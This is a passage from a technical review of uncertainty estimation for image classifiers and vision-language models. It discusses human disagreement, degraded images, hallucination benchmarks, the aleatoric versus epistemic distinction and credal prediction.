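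The reverse can also happen. Fifty passers-by may split evenly over the species in a sharp photograph of a willow warbler, while a model trained on labelled warblers identifies it easily. They may also all recognize a duck photographed from an odd angle when the model mistakes it for a goose. An uncertainty estimate that matched human disagreement perfectly would be high for the warbler and low for the duck, which is the wrong order for finding the model's errors.

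### Damaging images on purpose

Researchers can make an image harder without asking anyone to label it. On the five collections with human labels, Kirchhof and colleagues cropped each image and measured how often each model's uncertainty rose. Models whose uncertainty rose more often tended to have a higher R-AUROC (rank correlation 0.71). The earlier correlation of 0.54 is the relevant one for choosing a model in advance, because it came from cropping ImageNet images to predict performance on other datasets.

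Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues damaged photographs of birds, cars and products by blurring them, covering parts with grey boxes, zooming in strongly or adding random noise. The pretrained head's typical uncertainty rose with the strength of each kind of damage. The head's training included zooming but none of the other three changes, so the head had not simply learned to recognize those three.

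This is a useful minimum requirement, but an estimate could meet it and still not help the ornithologist much. A simple measure of image sharpness would also pass the blur test, even though it contains no information about bird species. In a collection of sharp photographs, most errors may come from confusing similar species, which blurring doesn't imitate.

Artificial and natural difficulty probably differ in other ways too. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues suggest this is why adding damaged images to the head's training didn't improve its ranking of errors.

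Some satellite images are naturally degraded, and BigEarthNet sets aside those with heavy cloud, cloud shadow or snow. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* compared uncertainties for these images and clean ones. Heads trained on French aerial photographs gave the degraded images higher uncertainties for all four sizes of transformer. The ImageNet heads, which had already ranked satellite images worse than chance, did not. A head that gives higher uncertainties to blurred photographs of birds may therefore fail to do so for satellite images obscured by cloud.

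### When damage makes the answer wrong

Uncertainty should rise most on the images where the damage causes an error. If an estimate rises by 0.2 on every blurred photograph, the rise indicates blur, but the ornithologist can't use it to find which birds the model now misidentifies.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM-UQBench* with vision-language models that give written answers to questions about images. They compared each model's answers about computer-generated scenes of simple objects before and after altering the image or the question. They counted a correct answer that became wrong as a hallucination, and correlated hallucinations with the change in uncertainty. The correlation was significantly positive in only 693 of 1,902 combinations of model, uncertainty score and alteration.

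That count probably makes the scores look worse than they are, because 597 of the combinations had fewer than ten hallucinations, too few for a reliable test. The median AUROC doesn't depend on significance tests, but it was also low, at 0.60, when the change in uncertainty was used to separate answers that became wrong from the others. The uncertainty after the alteration did better on its own, at 0.69. This second figure is more relevant to the ornithologist, who has no sharp version of the blurred photograph to compare it with.

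The alterations can also change the correct answer. Solarization, for example, inverts the bright parts of an image, which can change an object's colour. A model that correctly names the new colour then counts as hallucinating.

Wang and colleagues also used photographs taken by blind people, many of which are blurred, dark or badly framed. Semantic entropy, a common uncertainty score for vision-language models, is computed by asking the model the same question several times, grouping answers with the same meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this score separated 150 poor photographs from 150 clean ones with an AUROC of 0.85.

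For some models, answer length worked even better. With Gemma 4 12B, length alone had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer for 71% of the poor photographs and 3% of the clean ones, and a refusal is probably longer than an ordinary answer. After correcting for length, the best score based on repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.67. The correction may be too harsh, since refusing is a reasonable response to an unreadable photograph. Still, a high AUROC can come from refusals rather than from a good uncertainty score.

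### Whether the pretrained head measures only ambiguity

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues conclude that their head measures aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in an image, and not epistemic uncertainty, the model's lack of knowledge. They cite the tests with human labels and damaged images, and a comparison between unfamiliar datasets and ImageNet-21k. They reason that if the head measured lack of knowledge, it should give higher values to the unfamiliar datasets. It gave almost the same values to both, with an AUROC of 0.503 for telling them apart.

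The same result would appear if the head failed to detect images it couldn't assess reliably. A head that produced random numbers would also score about 0.5. The tests with human labels and damaged photographs rule out random numbers on everyday subjects, but the head's failures on house numbers and satellite images suggest that its estimates don't indicate when what it learned about hard images no longer applies.

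A pure measure of ambiguity also wouldn't necessarily have an AUROC of 0.5. If the product photographs were clearer on average than the ImageNet images, such a measure should give them lower values. An AUROC of 0.503 fits the claim only if the familiar and unfamiliar images are about equally ambiguous, which nobody checked. The same AUROC could also result if unfamiliarity raised the values slightly and clearer images lowered them by a similar amount.

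Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues consider it an advantage that the head ignores unfamiliarity, because every image in a new dataset is unfamiliar and this could hide differences in ambiguity. That would happen if unfamiliarity raised the uncertainty of some images much more than others for reasons unrelated to errors. If it raised the uncertainty of every bird photograph equally, their ranking would stay the same, and the ornithologist would also be warned that the head had not learned from such images.

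Human disagreement can't settle the question, because it also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The passers-by who disagreed about the willow warbler lacked an expert's knowledge. More training would have reduced their disagreement, so much of it was epistemic by the usual definition.

### The same blur as evidence for both kinds

Degraded images have a similar problem, since researchers use them to test different kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues treat a rise in uncertainty after blurring as evidence of aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the pretrained head, use corrupted ImageNet images as their test of epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that the corruption makes the images unlike the training data.

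Blur removes details that no model can recover, but a model trained on blurred photographs would still do better on them than one trained only on sharp ones. A rise in uncertainty after blurring could therefore come from the lost detail or from a lack of training on blurred photographs.

In the experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues described earlier, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from each method had a rank correlation of about 0.8 or more. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

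They got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by combining two separate estimates, ordinary class entropy and the Mahalanobis distance. The distance measures how far an embedding is from those of the training classes, and it was unrelated to human disagreement. They call this a promising direction, but the distance may work only under narrow conditions. They had tuned it on the same corruption strength they used in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength.

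Two estimates can also be uncorrelated without measuring the right things. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.048 between its two estimates for objects detected in video and takes this as confirmation that they are separate, but a random number would be just as uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. The paper's other evidence includes a drop in its epistemic estimate from 0.57 to 0.24 as the detector gets larger. However, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar decline as a possible fault, "epistemic collapse", in which a large model's epistemic estimate vanishes.

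Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, explain why such disputes are hard to resolve. Researchers have no agreed definition of the two kinds of uncertainty, and they usually test epistemic estimates indirectly, for instance by out-of-distribution detection. Success on that test doesn't prove an estimate correct, and even a perfect estimate could fail it. The pretrained head's score of 0.503 is therefore weak evidence that it contains no epistemic uncertainty.

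Wizgall and colleagues therefore combined real tables of measurements with artificial outcomes to build 13 datasets in which the true uncertainty is known. Most of the 17 methods they tested mainly tracked how widely the plausible answers were spread and missed errors that a model makes consistently. A model can also be consistently wrong about a new kind of image, but these tests included no images, so they don't show how often that happens.

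### Credal sets and human votes

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) use human votes differently in *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*. Their method gives each class a range of probabilities, such as 0.27 to 0.73 for "dog". These ranges define a credal set, which is a set of distributions that are plausible under the model. A wide range is supposed to indicate epistemic uncertainty, while an even split between classes indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

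The method raises or lowers the model's score for one class by an amount t. It stops when the labelled training images become too improbable under the changed model. If the original probability of the class is p, the new one is

p′ = p · eᵗ / (p · eᵗ + 1 − p)

Suppose a model gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of 0.5 each, and the largest allowed shift is 1 in either direction. The range for each is 0.27 to 0.73. If 60% of people say "dog" and 40% say "cat", both shares are within the ranges, so the set covers the human distribution. The set would not cover a 90 to 10 split. Ranges from 0 to 1 for every class would always cover the votes but be useless, so Hofman and colleagues also measure how narrow the ranges are.

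They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared its ranges with the votes in CIFAR-10H. Their method balanced coverage and narrowness better than three earlier methods, without training additional networks. It also worked with CLIP and two similar models, for which training an ensemble would take too much computation. The limit on t depends on labelled images, so even CLIP's ranges are probably not zero-shot estimates.

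Two examples illustrate the intended difference. In one, CLIP misclassifies a ship standing in a dock, out of the water, and the method gives wide probability ranges to "ship", "truck" and "automobile". Hofman and colleagues attribute this to epistemic uncertainty, because the setting is unusual. In the other, people disagree about whether an animal in an awkward pose is a dog or a cat, and the credal set covers their votes.

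The formula limits how well the method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The allowed shifts are the same for every image, so each range depends only on the class and its original probability. If CLIP gives the same probabilities to an ambiguous animal and to a clear photograph of something unfamiliar, both get the same credal set. The method can describe how far CLIP's probabilities might reasonably move, but it can't detect an unfamiliar image whose probabilities look ordinary.
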